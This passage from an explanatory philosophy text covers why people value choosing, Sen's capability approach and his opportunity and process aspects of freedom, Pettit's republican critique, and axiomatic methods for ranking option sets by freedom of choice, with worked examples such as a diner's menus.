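Brain studies have the same limitation. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), the psychologists Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found that activity in brain regions involved in processing reward increased when people expected a chance to choose. Other studies cited by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found more activity in the striatum, one of these regions, when people obtained an outcome by choosing it. This is good evidence that people find choosing rewarding and don't merely say so. But the brain also responds to money as a reward, and money is valuable only for what it can buy, so these responses don't show that choice is valuable in itself.

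People could plausibly come to value choosing even when it gains them nothing, because it has so often benefited them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that things we choose usually suit us better than things others choose for us, and that we learn more from results we brought about. Over time, choosing itself may have come to feel good. People would then carry this feeling into a laboratory where the usual benefits are missing, much as someone who grew up poor may go on saving when she has more than she can spend.

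If this explanation is right, people would pay the premium whether or not choice was valuable for its own sake, so their paying it would be weak evidence of intrinsic value. Choice might still have intrinsic value, since a feeling that began as a useful habit could be directed at something worth having. To show that it does, philosophers need an argument such as Hurka's about agency, because the amounts participants paid cannot establish it.

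A defender of intrinsic value can reply that what people value when they understand the costs is at least some evidence of what is worth valuing. This reply depends on participants knowing what they were giving up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think their participants did know, because people's estimates of how well they delegated were accurate on average, and those who thought they delegated better generally did. But the correlation was modest, at 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains. Someone can also know that she decides wrongly a quarter of the time without knowing that nearly all her errors are choices she should have delegated. A better test would be to show participants how much they were giving up and see whether they continued.

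Why people give up money to decide for themselves matters to anyone who advises them or decides on their behalf. Owens and colleagues observe that people who lose money through overconfidence are clearly worse off, but that this is much less clear for people who give up money for control they want. An adviser who prevented the second kind of loss would be taking away control that people had chosen to pay for.

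An adviser should not assume that everybody wants to pay for control. Delegating a decision means losing control, but it can also relieve a person of responsibility, and *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* presents a model that allows for both. An experiment measures only the net effect, so someone who pays no premium to decide for herself might still have a strong wish for control, offset by an equally strong wish not to be blamed. The wish to avoid blame is probably the stronger one in decisions like those facing the parents in Gerald Dworkin's example after a prenatal test, but the experiments, which use coloured shapes, have not tested such decisions. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* cites a body of evidence that people often find choice undesirable, though its own subject is people who decide badly and give up their freedom of choice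 to coercive leaders in return for economic security.

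## Opportunity and process in Sen's account of freedom

People who pay to keep a decision seem to care about how a result comes about as well as what they get. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen includes both concerns in his account of freedom. The *opportunity aspect* of a person's freedom is what she is able to achieve. The *process aspect* concerns how things come about, including whether somebody forced them on her.

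### Functionings and capability sets

Sen describes opportunities in terms of what people can do and be. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, moving about or taking part in the life of her community. Her *capability set* contains every combination of functionings open to her, and she lives one of them. A capability set is therefore an option set whose members are ways of living.

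A capability set has to contain combinations of functionings because people cannot always have together what they can have separately. Suppose a cleaner could eat well by working two jobs, or take one job and see her children in the evenings but eat badly. If we asked about one functioning at a time, we would find that she can be well nourished and that she can spend time with her children, but her capability set shows that she cannot do both.

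Sen prefers capabilities to income or possessions because people differ in what they can do with the same things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates this with a bicycle, which gives most people transport but is no use to someone without legs. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, notes that a person with a high metabolic rate needs more food, and so more income, to be as well nourished as others. He does not rely on people's satisfaction either, because a disabled man who has resigned himself to staying at home may be contented and still lack the freedom to move about.

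Judging countries by capabilities instead of income can change which ones seem to be doing well. In 1984, South Africa's national income was $2,340 per head and its life expectancy was 54 years. Sri Lanka's income was $360 per head, but its life expectancy was 70. Life expectancy measures what people achieved, not what they were free to do, but Sen treats it as evidence of freedom because people who are able to live longer nearly always do.

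This inference fails when people turn down something they could have. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Gandhi was no better nourished than a starving famine victim, so their functioning was the same, but their freedom was very different because only Gandhi's capability set included being well fed.

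The difference affects what a government should do. The famine victim needs food, while feeding Gandhi by force would take away his freedom to fast. Sen similarly argues that immigrants may have a strong claim to be free to keep their ancestral customs, but that this gives no one a reason to make them keep those customs, or even to want them to.

### Valuing a set by its best member or for itself

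Economists usually value a set of options by its best member. If Gandhi and someone with nothing to eat both wanted above all to go without food, this rule would value their sets equally, because both could do what they most wanted. It would miss Gandhi's advantage of also being able to eat.

Sen thinks the usual rule is plausible only if freedom is valuable purely as a means. He also warns against confusing three questions: how free a person is, how much her freedom contributes to her well-being, and how it should count when we judge a society. A shopper may lose nothing that matters to her when every product except her favourite disappears, but it does not follow that she is as free as before.

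Sen suggests two ways of taking the lost options into account. We could treat choosing as a functioning in its own right, so that a person whose alternatives disappear can no longer do something valuable. Or we could describe each functioning more fully, to include what the person could have done instead. He calls these *refined* functionings. Fasting is one, because it consists of going without food when one could eat. In his notation, x/S means choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, the person may go on doing x, but she now does x/T.

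Suppose a devout woman values fasting at 8, eating normally at 6, and going without food because she has none at 1. While her cupboard is full, she fasts, and her best option is worth 8. If a thief empties the cupboard, she still goes without food, but her best option is now worth 1. The ordinary description of what she does is simply "going without food", and on that description her option is still available and she has lost nothing. Refined functionings let us value a set by its best member and still count the loss, because how we describe that member depends on what else is in the set.

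Refined functionings conflict with a common test of rationality, which requires that someone who chooses x from a larger set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper and to reading none. If the government banned all the others, he might stop reading newspapers. His reaction seems reasonable, but it fails the test as economists normally describe the options. Treating *The Times* as a different option when it is the only permitted newspaper would avoid the failure, but the test would then rule out nothing, because any change to the set would also change its members.

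The method therefore needs a judgment about which alternatives make a difference. Being able to eat turns going hungry into fasting, but being able to buy a tenth brand of washing powder does not turn buying the ninth into a different activity. To make this judgment, we have to consider what the options mean to the person who has them, not just count them. This moves away from Carter's idea that freedom is valuable whatever one is free to do. In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) reports that Sen has argued against Carter on this point, holding that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values those things. Economists have since proposed many formal rankings of option sets, and they disagree about how much such judgments should count.

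### Natasha's evening

Sen's main example of the two aspects is about a woman called Natasha, who decides to go out one evening. She has thought about it and judges it the ideal thing to do, and it poses no particular risk to her safety. Sen considers three ways the evening could go:

- Natasha goes out because she has decided to, and nothing is wrong with either aspect of her freedom.
- Some authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out. She does exactly what she would have done anyway, but they have forced her to do it. This violates the process aspect.
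- The guardians make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes. They have again forced her to do something, and it is also something she would never have chosen. This violates both aspects.

Comparing the first two versions of the evening also holds the result fixed while varying the choice. Natasha may lose several of the benefits of choice that other writers have identified. The order may insult her, or she may resent the outing, as Olsaretti's cyclist resents cycling under threat of dismissal. Sen's complaint about the process applies even if she loses none of these benefits, because the guardians have still forced her to leave.

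He adds that the order to go out may also affect her opportunities a little, since we could reasonably count having options, and valuing a free choice, as part of a person's opportunities. But being made to polish shoes is a much bigger loss of opportunity, so the two orders differ mainly in the opportunity aspect.

Natasha could also lose only an opportunity. Suppose nobody interferes with her, but a flood closes the road and she has to stay at home. Sen thinks that losses like this can be terrible on a larger scale. Many modern famines occurred when there was about as much food as usual, because groups such as landless labourers could no longer afford to buy it. Famines can happen even if everyone respects everyone else's property and nobody prevents anyone from looking for work. A theory that condemned only interference would give us no grounds for objecting to such famines.

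### Why capabilities leave out process

Sen argues that people can have good opportunities without a fair process, just as they can be free from interference without having opportunities. A person's capabilities are facts about how well placed she is as an individual, so knowing them is not enough to judge whether institutions treated people fairly or whether citizens could use fair procedures.

Sen gives an example that he admits is harsh. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive equally good medical care. If we cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live a long life, we would have a reason to give men more care. Suppose that equal care would let men live to 78 and women to 82 on average, and that moving doctors from women to men would bring both averages to 80. That capability would then be equal, but a woman with pneumonia would receive worse treatment than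 a man with the same illness because of her sex. Sen thinks that fairness in the process could sensibly override equality of capability here.

One possible objection is that Sen himself supports spending more on some people than on others, since he argues that a disabled person needs more resources to have the same opportunities. It may then seem inconsistent to let a town spend more on wheelchair users but not on men. One answer is that wheelchair users need something different, such as a ramp, while extra doctors for men would give them better treatment than women for the same complaint. A supporter of the extra doctors could reply that a shorter life is also a special need, and it is not obvious how to tell which disadvantages justify unequal treatment. This is a disagreement about fairness, and a list of capabilities is not enough to settle it.

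Sen makes a similar point about trials. A court that sentences someone without a proper trial violates his rights, whatever verdict a fair trial would have reached. This is also why Sen does not think he has a theory of justice based on capability alone. He would compare how well off people are by their capabilities, instead of by their shares of income and other all-purpose means, as Rawls does. He would keep Rawls's separate concerns with liberty and with opening jobs and offices to everyone.

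The process aspect covers more than direct orders. Foster returns to Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering, and describes three ways her choice of teaching might have been compromised. In *agenda manipulation*, society removes engineering and most other careers from her options because it thinks them unsuitable for women. In *preference manipulation*, people in her village put heavy pressure on her to share a local chieftain's preferences. In *choice manipulation*, a government official makes the choice for her.

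Foster points out that we may think worse of the outcome in each case even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, because she had little control and depended on luck and other people's whims. But the cases affect her opportunities differently. Society directly reduces her option set when it removes engineering from the list. When the official chooses for her, she has only one career open to her, however many the official considered. The chieftain may leave every career open, and if his pressure has made Jill want to teach, she will appear to have got exactly what she wanted from a wide range of options. His interference is the hardest to detect by looking at her opportunities, and it resembles the manipulation that Raz thought could destroy a person's independence without closing any of her options.

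### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that people can maximise and still care about the process, including who chooses. Economists often suppose that a rational person maximises by ranking the possible results and choosing the best one she can get, which seems to leave out how she gets it. Sen distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, which are end results alone, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which also include how those results came about.

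Sen's example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she may not want to rush over and take it, so she sits somewhere else. If we look only at who ends up in which chair, she seems to have chosen something worse than she could have had. But the comprehensive outcome includes how she gets the chair, and she prefers a plainer chair to grabbing the best one. Scanlon's wish to stay out of the decision between his friend and a stranger has the same form, since he might welcome the appointment of either without wanting to make it himself.

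Sen also thinks that the act of choosing matters because people often have to choose before they have decided what is best. A guest who can't decide between two chairs must eventually sit in one, and this need not mean that she has judged it better. This affects what we can infer from people's choices, but not whether processes matter.

Comprehensive outcomes may seem to make the process aspect unnecessary. We could treat Natasha's "going out by her own decision" and "going out under orders" as different outcomes. The guardians' order would then remove the first from her option set, and what looked like a bad process would be a lost opportunity. Sen's remark that the order may also reduce her opportunities suggests that he partly accepts this.

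The redescription works well as long as Natasha values making her own decision. But suppose she does not care who decides and is equally happy with either kind of outing. The order then takes away no opportunity she values, yet the guardians have still forced her to leave. We could instead use the value people normally place on deciding how to spend an evening, as Scanlon does when he assesses laws and institutions. The order would then count as a loss of opportunity, but Natasha's complaint would no longer be about what she herself had missed.

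The medical example is harder to redescribe. Suppose we count "a long life under an even-handed health service" as an outcome. Giving men more care removes this outcome from everyone's set, including the men's, although the women are the ones wronged. We could instead count "a long life without unfair treatment", which only the women lose. But to know that, we must already have judged that the scheme treats them unfairly, so the comprehensive description only records a judgment we have made about the process.

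Counting bad processes as part of outcomes also leaves open how we should respond to them. If an evening is worse when someone is forced to go out, then fewer such evenings are better, and an official might order Natasha out to stop the guardians from forcing five other women to go out. People who think we should respect freedom rather than promote it would object to using Natasha this way.

Sen has less reason to object. In his 1987 lecture, he argued that it is inconsistent to care about protecting people from interference and yet ask only that we not interfere ourselves when others are about to. He therefore wants violations of freedom to count among the consequences we weigh. He allows that a deliberate violation may be especially bad and so count for more than an equal loss that nobody caused. In principle, this could stop the official from sacrificing Natasha to protect one other woman,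 but presumably not if the sacrifice would protect enough other women.

### Whether this stretches the word "freedom" too far

Some critics accept that capabilities are valuable but doubt that all of them are freedoms. The political philosopher Susan Okin thought it was hard to call good health and nourishment freedoms without stretching the word to cover everything of central value to human beings. Sen replied that she had misread him. In his view, the freedom is being able to be well nourished, not being well nourished. A person can have that ability without using it, as Gandhi did when he fasted.

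This is a good reply about food, but Okin's worry is harder to dismiss in other cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen holds that eradicating malaria from a region enhances its residents' capability, even though it gives them no additional options. They can no longer choose to live in a malarial area. It is more natural to say that eradication has made them healthier than that it has made them freer.

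The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen's view overestimates how much freedom and activity contribute to well-being. Cohen thought we should look at what people actually achieve as well as what they can achieve. He called Sen's view *athletic* because it seems to imply that people live well only if they bring about most of what is good in their lives through their own choices and efforts. Sen answered that he never intended this, and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen.

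Pettit defends Sen by explaining how a person can be free without doing anything. Sen had discussed an unconscious patient whose doctors avoid a treatment because they know she would refuse it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. She exercises no control, but what happens to her depends on what she would have chosen. Sen calls this *indirect* freedom, as opposed to the *direct* freedom of a patient who is awake and refuses the treatment herself. Similarly, a diner who lets her companion order for her may keep her freedom if he orders what she would have ordered.

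Pettit adds that the patient must get what she wants *because* she wants it. If the doctors had simply run out of the drug, they would have satisfied her preference by accident, and she would have had no freedom in the matter. But other people can follow someone's preferences in many ways. They may act on her earlier instructions, or guess what she wants because she will dismiss them if they often get it wrong. She may even leave them to it without checking, as long as she would step in if the results stopped suiting her. Pettit calls this *virtual* control. In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), he explains that the distinction between active and virtual control is independent of Sen's distinction between direct and indirect freedom.

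This answers Cohen's charge that Sen expects people to be active all the time, but it helps less with people who have no relevant preferences. A baby whose parents feed her well is better off than one who goes hungry, and the reason is that she is fed, not that she could have chosen otherwise. For babies, Cohen seems right that we should look directly at what they achieve.

Pettit also thinks a person is free to choose between two things only if she would get whichever one she preferred. Otherwise, as Isaiah Berlin argued, a prisoner could become free just by coming to like prison. By this test, the residents are not free with respect to malaria, since they could not have it if they wanted it. Sen's defenders should probably accept this and reply that better health lets the residents work, travel and study on days when they would have been ill. Eradication removes an option that hardly anyone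 wants and opens up many that people do want, so it can increase their overall freedom. But eradication would still be good if the residents did nothing with the extra days except feel well, and Okin is right that we do not need the word "freedom" to explain why.

### Options held at another person's discretion

Pettit thinks Sen's reasoning leads to a further requirement. Suppose the guardians let Natasha go out or stay in as she pleases because they like her, but could stop her if they lost patience. Her preference decides what happens whether she prefers to go out or stay in, so she passes the test that the prisoner failed. But it does so only because the guardians favour her.

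Pettit argues that this is too fragile to count as freedom, for much the same reason as before. If options held by favour were enough, someone whose masters constantly interfere with her could make herself free by learning to flatter them or by getting better at hiding what she does. It seems absurd that anyone could become free through self-abasement and deceit. On the resulting view, which he calls *republican*, people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody is in a position to interfere with them at will.

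In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses Pettit's favourite example, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do almost anything a woman of her time could do. He forbids her to eat macaroons, but she can hide them in her skirts. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, because Torvald could withdraw his permission at any time.

Sen replied with three cases about a disabled woman, which Qizilbash describes. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In the second, she can go out whenever she likes because volunteers, acting from goodwill, always help her. In the third, she can do the same because she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On the republican view, she is unfree in the second case as well as the first, since she depends on the volunteers' goodwill. Sen finds this implausible, because she can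 go wherever she wants in the second case and is stuck at home in the first. He therefore thinks the republican idea can supplement his account of capability but not replace it.

Sen's reply is convincing about the woman nobody helps, but it leaves open how having volunteers differs from having servants. Pettit's complaint about fragility could mean that the volunteers might not come. If so, Sen can count this as a loss of opportunity, and the complaint may not favour servants. Suppose that the volunteers fail to appear one evening in a hundred, while the servants are ill or hand in their notice five evenings in a hundred. The woman with volunteers then has the more reliable opportunity. If having servants is still better in some way, it must be because they have no right to refuse her, whereas she has no complaint against a volunteer who decides to stay at home. This concerns her standing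 in relation to other people, which would not change if the volunteers were more reliable.

Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach can take this into account without adopting the republican view. If the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, she can both go out and keep her self-respect only if she has servants, so her capability sets differ in the two cases. Sen often mentions self-respect as a functioning, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes its social bases in her list of central capabilities.

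This suggestion works for people who find dependence humiliating, but not everyone does. The woman might enjoy her neighbours' company and think no less of herself for needing them. Pettit would still say that she depends on their favour. If Nora's self-respect were undamaged because she had never questioned her marriage, we might think this made her situation worse. Near the end of the play she says that she either came to share Torvald's tastes or pretended to, so she could not have relied on her feelings to judge whether she was free.

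Other philosophers have tried to keep Pettit's concern with security without adopting the rest of the republican view. In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) defend a position between Pettit's and the liberal view, associated with Berlin, that people are free if nobody interferes with them. List and Valentini agree with Pettit that the absence of constraints must be *robust*. Nora is free only if Torvald leaves her alone and she would remain safe from his interference if his mood changed.

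List and Valentini disagree with republicans about whether freedom is *moralized*, meaning that we need moral judgments to decide what counts as a loss of it. Republicans usually hold that a law does not make citizens less free if they have proper control over the government that makes it. On List and Valentini's view, a constraint reduces freedom whether or not it is justified. A good law against dangerous driving makes drivers less free, and we should defend it by pointing to the lives it saves. This separates how free people are from what they may complain about, as Sen also wants to do. But we still have to decide how robust the absence of a constraint must be for someone to count as free. Almost any option would disappear if enough other people changed their minds about it, so a very strict standard would imply that people are free to do almost nothing.

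List and Valentini's requirement makes a difference in a case that Sen's three versions of Natasha's evening do not cover. Suppose the guardians have written an order to expel her from the house if she decides to stay in. She goes out as planned, and the order is never used, just as Black's device stayed idle while Jones voted. Nobody has forced her to do anything, so on a narrow reading the process aspect is intact. The opportunity aspect is intact too if we value her options by the best of them. Yet she was not free to stay at home. We can explain this by valuing her option set for itself, since it did not include staying in, or by adopting their requirement that the guardians would not have interfered even if she had changed her mind.

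## Measuring freedom of choice by ranking option sets

If Natasha's option set was worth less because staying at home was not in it, we need a way to compare option sets. Economists usually list conditions, called axioms, that a sensible comparison should meet, and then work out which rankings meet them all. Cote thinks this works better than looking for some quantity in the world that makes people free. The method also leaves open what an option is, so we can apply it to dishes, careers or kinds of speech.

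### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

The best-known result comes from the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Suppose there are finitely many possible options. Write A ≽ B to mean that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B to mean that it offers more, and A ~ B to mean that they offer the same. The ranking must be consistent, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It need not compare every pair of sets. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms:

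- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y}. Someone who can only have fish is exactly as free as someone who can only have curry.
- *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Having two different options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
- *Independence*: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, makes no difference to how they compare.

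The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one where A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B. We can prove this in three steps.

1. Indifference gives {fish} ~ {curry}. If we add stew to both, independence gives {fish, stew} ~ {curry, stew}. In the same way, we can swap any option for a new one without changing how much freedom a set offers. By making one swap after another, we can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so sets of the same size offer the same freedom.
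2. Strict monotonicity gives {fish, curry} ≻ {fish}. If we add stew to both, independence gives {fish, curry, stew} ≻ {fish, stew}. So removing an option always reduces freedom.
3. If A has more members than B, remove options from A until the two are the same size. What remains of A offers as much freedom as B, and A offers more than what remains of it. So A ≻ B.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves described the principle that follows from their axioms as "naive", though each axiom looks harmless. Foster loosened the axioms to find out which one is responsible. If we require only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets offer the same freedom. If we also allow two unequal sets to become equal in freedom when we add the same option to both, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of ten, a menu of 300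 dishes would offer no more freedom than a menu of ten. That may appeal to people who think we need enough options rather than as many as possible, but ten awful dishes would still count as much as ten good ones. Foster concludes that the key axiom is indifference between no-choice situations, because it prevents us from considering what the options are like.

### Objections to the axioms

The diner's menu of fish, stew and curry was worth 9.8 points to her on average. If the restaurant adds liver, which she would never eat, the number of options rises from three to four, but the expected value of her best option is still 9.8. If it instead replaced all three dishes with liver, tripe and brawn, none of which she can stand, she would still have three options.

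Sen made a similar objection to counting. In his example, which Foster discusses, one set contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and the other contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Under counting, the two sets offer equal freedom. We can avoid this result by rejecting indifference between no-choice situations. If we accept that having only fish makes the diner as free as having only liver, we can also replace the other good dishes with bad ones, one at a time, without changing how free the diner is.

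Cote defends the axiom. He thinks two people who have no choice are obviously equally unfree, even if one of them enjoys the only thing he can do. He can still say that the three good options are worth more, because he distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how valuable it is. This is a reasonable position, but it means we may learn little about who is better off from knowing who has more freedom.

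Philosophers who care about what people are prevented from doing have a different reason to reject the axiom. Hillel Steiner measures freedom as F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions open to a person and U is the number that others prevent. Suppose two people can each do only one thing, but others prevent the first from doing three things and the second from doing 99. Their scores are 1/4 and 1/100, although neither has any choice. Cote takes this as a reason to reject measures like Steiner's.

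Strict monotonicity is hard to accept when nobody could want the extra option. Cote reports that Pattanaik and Xu turned against this axiom and independence because together they led to ranking sets by the number of options. In 1998 they proposed that an option adds to a person's freedom if a rational person could prefer it to all her existing options, and adds nothing if no rational person could prefer it to any of them. A plate of gravel would then add nothing to the menu, but liver would add something, since plenty of people like it. This makes sense for measuring how free the restaurant leaves its customers in general, but not for measuring what the menu is worth to this diner.

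The axioms also assume that people never end up with an option by accident. Foster notes that the economist Walter Bossert criticised Pattanaik and Xu for this assumption. It fails for the diner who sometimes ordered at random, which is why adding liver to the menu harmed that diner.

Finally, counting treats every option as either open or closed. Cote proposes giving each option a value from 0 to 1, depending on how much the world would have to change before the person lost it. If Natasha's guardians could easily withdraw each of her ten options, each might count for 0.2, giving her a total of 2. A neighbour with ten completely secure options would score 10. Carter and Ronen Shnayderman object to such measures because a person could always easily have died, which would have closed every option at once. All her options would then be equally fragile. Cote replies that we could instead measure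 how widely circumstances could vary without closing the option.

### Near-duplicates and diversity

Independence can give implausible results when options are nearly the same, a problem Pattanaik and Xu raised themselves. Indifference implies that a traveller who can only take a train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. If both can also take a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free. But the traveller who can choose between a train and a car seems to have more choice than the one who can choose only between two colours of car.

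A simple solution is to count kinds of options. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed that we decide beforehand which options are similar, sort each set into as few groups of similar options as possible, and count the groups. Two cars and a train make two groups. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) showed that this rule follows from indifference between no-choice situations and two further conditions that take similarity into account. So the rule addresses the problem of the cars, but not Sen's objection. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) partly avoids the problem of the cars by counting only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the person choosing.

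Similarity is usually a matter of degree, though, which is hard to take into account. It seems natural that, of two options we could add to a set, the one that differs more from its closest match in the set adds more freedom. But Martin van Hees proved, as Cote reports, that no consistent ranking can follow this rule once there are at least four possible options.

To see how it can fail, suppose a restaurant can serve fried fish, fish stew, beef stew and lamb stew, and we score how different they are. The two fish dishes differ by 2, and so do the two meat stews. Fish stew differs from each meat stew by 4, and fried fish differs from each of them by 6. Now compare three menus:

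- P: fish stew, beef stew, lamb stew
- Q: fried fish, fish stew, lamb stew
- R: fried fish, beef stew, lamb stew

P and Q share fish stew and lamb stew. P adds beef stew and Q adds fried fish, and each differs by 2 from the nearest shared dish, so P ~ Q. Q and R share fried fish and lamb stew, and the dishes they add also each differ by 2 from the nearest shared dish, so Q ~ R. P and R should therefore offer the same freedom. But P and R share the two meat stews, and R's fried fish differs from these by 6, while P's fish stew differs by only 4. So R ≻ P, which is a contradiction.

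In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoid such contradictions by giving a weight to each feature that options can have. The diversity of a set is the total weight of all the features that at least one of its options has. If travelling by road and travelling by rail each have a weight of 1, and each car colour has a weight of 0.1, then a blue car and a red car score 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, while a blue car and a train score 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. This measure is a special case of Kreps's formula, in which each feature works like a possible taste that any option with the feature would satisfy. If every option had one feature of its own and all the weights were equal, the measure would rank sets by their number of options.

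Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, mentions this theory as one of the more promising accounts of variety. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a person buying a car for a wedding might give colour much more weight than a commuter would.

### Rankings based on what people want

Another approach replaces indifference between no-choice situations with the condition that {x} ≽ {y} exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. Foster shows that if we combine this with weaker versions of the other axioms and one further condition, we must value a set by its best member. Under the further condition, if A offers at least as much freedom as B and at least as much as D, then A offers at least as much as B and D combined. Counting options violates the further condition, because A, B and D may have two options each while B and D combined have four.

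Valuing a set by its best member deals with Sen's three terrible options, but gives no credit for having more than one good option. Foster describes several compromises. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rankings that compare the best members first and use the number of options to break ties, or do the reverse. Sen suggested that A offers at least as much freedom as B if we can pair each option in B with a different option in A that is at least as good. This rule ranks the three good options above the three terrible ones, but it leaves some pairs of sets unranked, about 15% of them when there are five options and the person is never indifferent between any two.

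Foster thinks these compromises are arbitrary unless we can explain why options matter even when a person would never choose them. Uncertainty about her preferences, like Jill's, is one explanation. In the ranking he calls *effective freedom*, A offers at least as much freedom as B if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. The table applies this ranking to the diner.

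| Menu | Number of dishes | Best in fish mood | Best in curry mood | Best in stew mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, stew | 2 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Fish, curry | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Stew, curry | 2 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Fish, stew, curry | 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Fish, stew, curry, liver | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |

The menu of three offers more effective freedom than any menu of two, because it is at least as good in every mood and better in at least one. Adding liver makes no difference. But we can't rank the menus of two against one another, because which is better depends on the mood.

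One way to compare the menus is to count the dishes each one *effectively* includes. A menu effectively includes a dish if, whatever the diner's mood, something on the menu is at least as good. The menu of fish, stew and curry effectively includes liver, so it scores 4 whether or not the restaurant serves liver. A menu with only two of these three dishes scores 3, because it effectively includes liver but not the missing dish.

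Effective freedom assumes that the diner will know her mood when she orders. Sen also proposed a stricter ranking for people who must choose before they know their preferences. For one set to rank at least as high as another, it must contain a single option that is at least as good as everything in the other set, whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. Many sets can't be compared this way. Even the menu of fish and curry doesn't rank at least as high as itself, because neither dish is best in both moods.

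The timing of a choice can also change which options are useful, as Foster illustrates with Sen's example about choosing films. Suppose the diner could only be in a fish mood or a curry mood. If she ordered at the table, she would never order stew, so adding it to a menu of fish and curry would not increase her effective freedom. But if she had to order a week ahead and wanted to avoid a bad evening, she might well order stew, because it is worth 6 points in either mood, while fish could turn out to be worth only 3 and curry only 2.

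Arrow thought that a useful measure of freedom must be able to compare any two sets, so he used the probability-weighted average, shown in the last column of the table. It ranks fish and curry above fish and stew, but small changes in the probabilities can reverse the order. If the diner were as likely to be in a stew mood as a curry mood, with a probability of 0.25 for each, fish and stew would be worth 8.75 and fish and curry only 8.5. Foster points out that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if and only if it scores at least as high on Arrow's measure whatever the probabilities.

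Arrow's measure can also reduce to counting options. Suppose we know nothing about someone's tastes, so we treat the 24 ways she might rank four dishes, leaving out ties, as equally likely. Her favourite dish is worth 4 points, her second favourite 3, and so on down to 1. Any menu with one dish is then worth 2.5 points on average. A menu with two is worth 3.33, a menu with three is worth 3.75, and a menu with all four is worth 4. With n possible dishes, a menu of k is worth k(n + 1)/(k + 1) on average.

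Menus of the same size are worth the same because we have no information to distinguish one dish from another. A larger menu is always worth more because any extra dish might turn out to be the diner's favourite. Arrow's measure therefore ranks menus by the number of dishes, although each extra dish adds less than the one before.

This is a good defence of counting when we are that ignorant. Parents who have no idea which occupation will suit their child are in something like this position. But we usually know more about people than this. To justify counting liver as equal to fish, we would have to think the diner was as likely to love one as the other.

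### Whether a ranking can avoid judging what options are worth

Governments may have reasons to ignore some of what they know. Garnett argues that liberal governments should avoid taking sides in many disagreements about how to live, so they need a reasonably neutral way to measure their citizens' freedom. His reasons include those of Mill and Hayek, and the risk that officials are wrong about what is valuable.

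Carter tries to meet this need with a physical measure, based on how much a person could change by moving her body. In Cote's example, someone whose clap could start an avalanche is freer in this respect than someone whose clap could not, in proportion to the extra space and time the avalanche would cover. Carter thinks this measure also solves the problem of near-duplicates. A second brand of washing powder adds little freedom because a person could already do nearly all the same things with the first.

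Garnett doubts that a physical measure will always work. If one restaurant has fifty different wines and another has fifty bottles of merlot, drinking any of them would have much the same physical effects, but the first restaurant clearly offers more variety. Cote adds that such a measure is very difficult to use for a particular freedom, such as freedom of speech, because we would have to estimate the bodily movements and foreseeable consequences of everything a person could say.

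If we measure variety directly, we have to decide which differences matter. Garnett discusses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that someone who could be a baseball pitcher or a poet was freer than someone who could be a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in baseball. Crocker's judgment depends on grouping jobs by the kind of work they involve. If we grouped them by first letter, "pitcher" and "poet" would count as similar and "pitcher" and "shortstop" as different. The only reason we don't group them that way is that we have no interest in the first letters of jobs.

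Judgments about variety are often less controversial than judgments about which options are better. Garnett notes that people who disagree fundamentally about abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion offers more variety than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. He therefore recommends taking into account the value of particular options, their variety, and their number. Counting options as well as considering their variety protects people to some extent against a government that has grouped options badly. He does not say how to combine the three, and argues that the right balance depends on how strong our reasons for neutrality are.

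The economist Robert Sugden thinks that even counting options cannot be neutral, because we must first divide up what people can do, and any way of doing this is biased against ideas that nobody has had yet. He asks why we should measure changes in the world as a physicist would, rather than as a biologist or an artist. Garnett replies that our reasons for valuing opportunity can tell us which measure to use. We can disagree about which measure is best without concluding that measurement is impossible.

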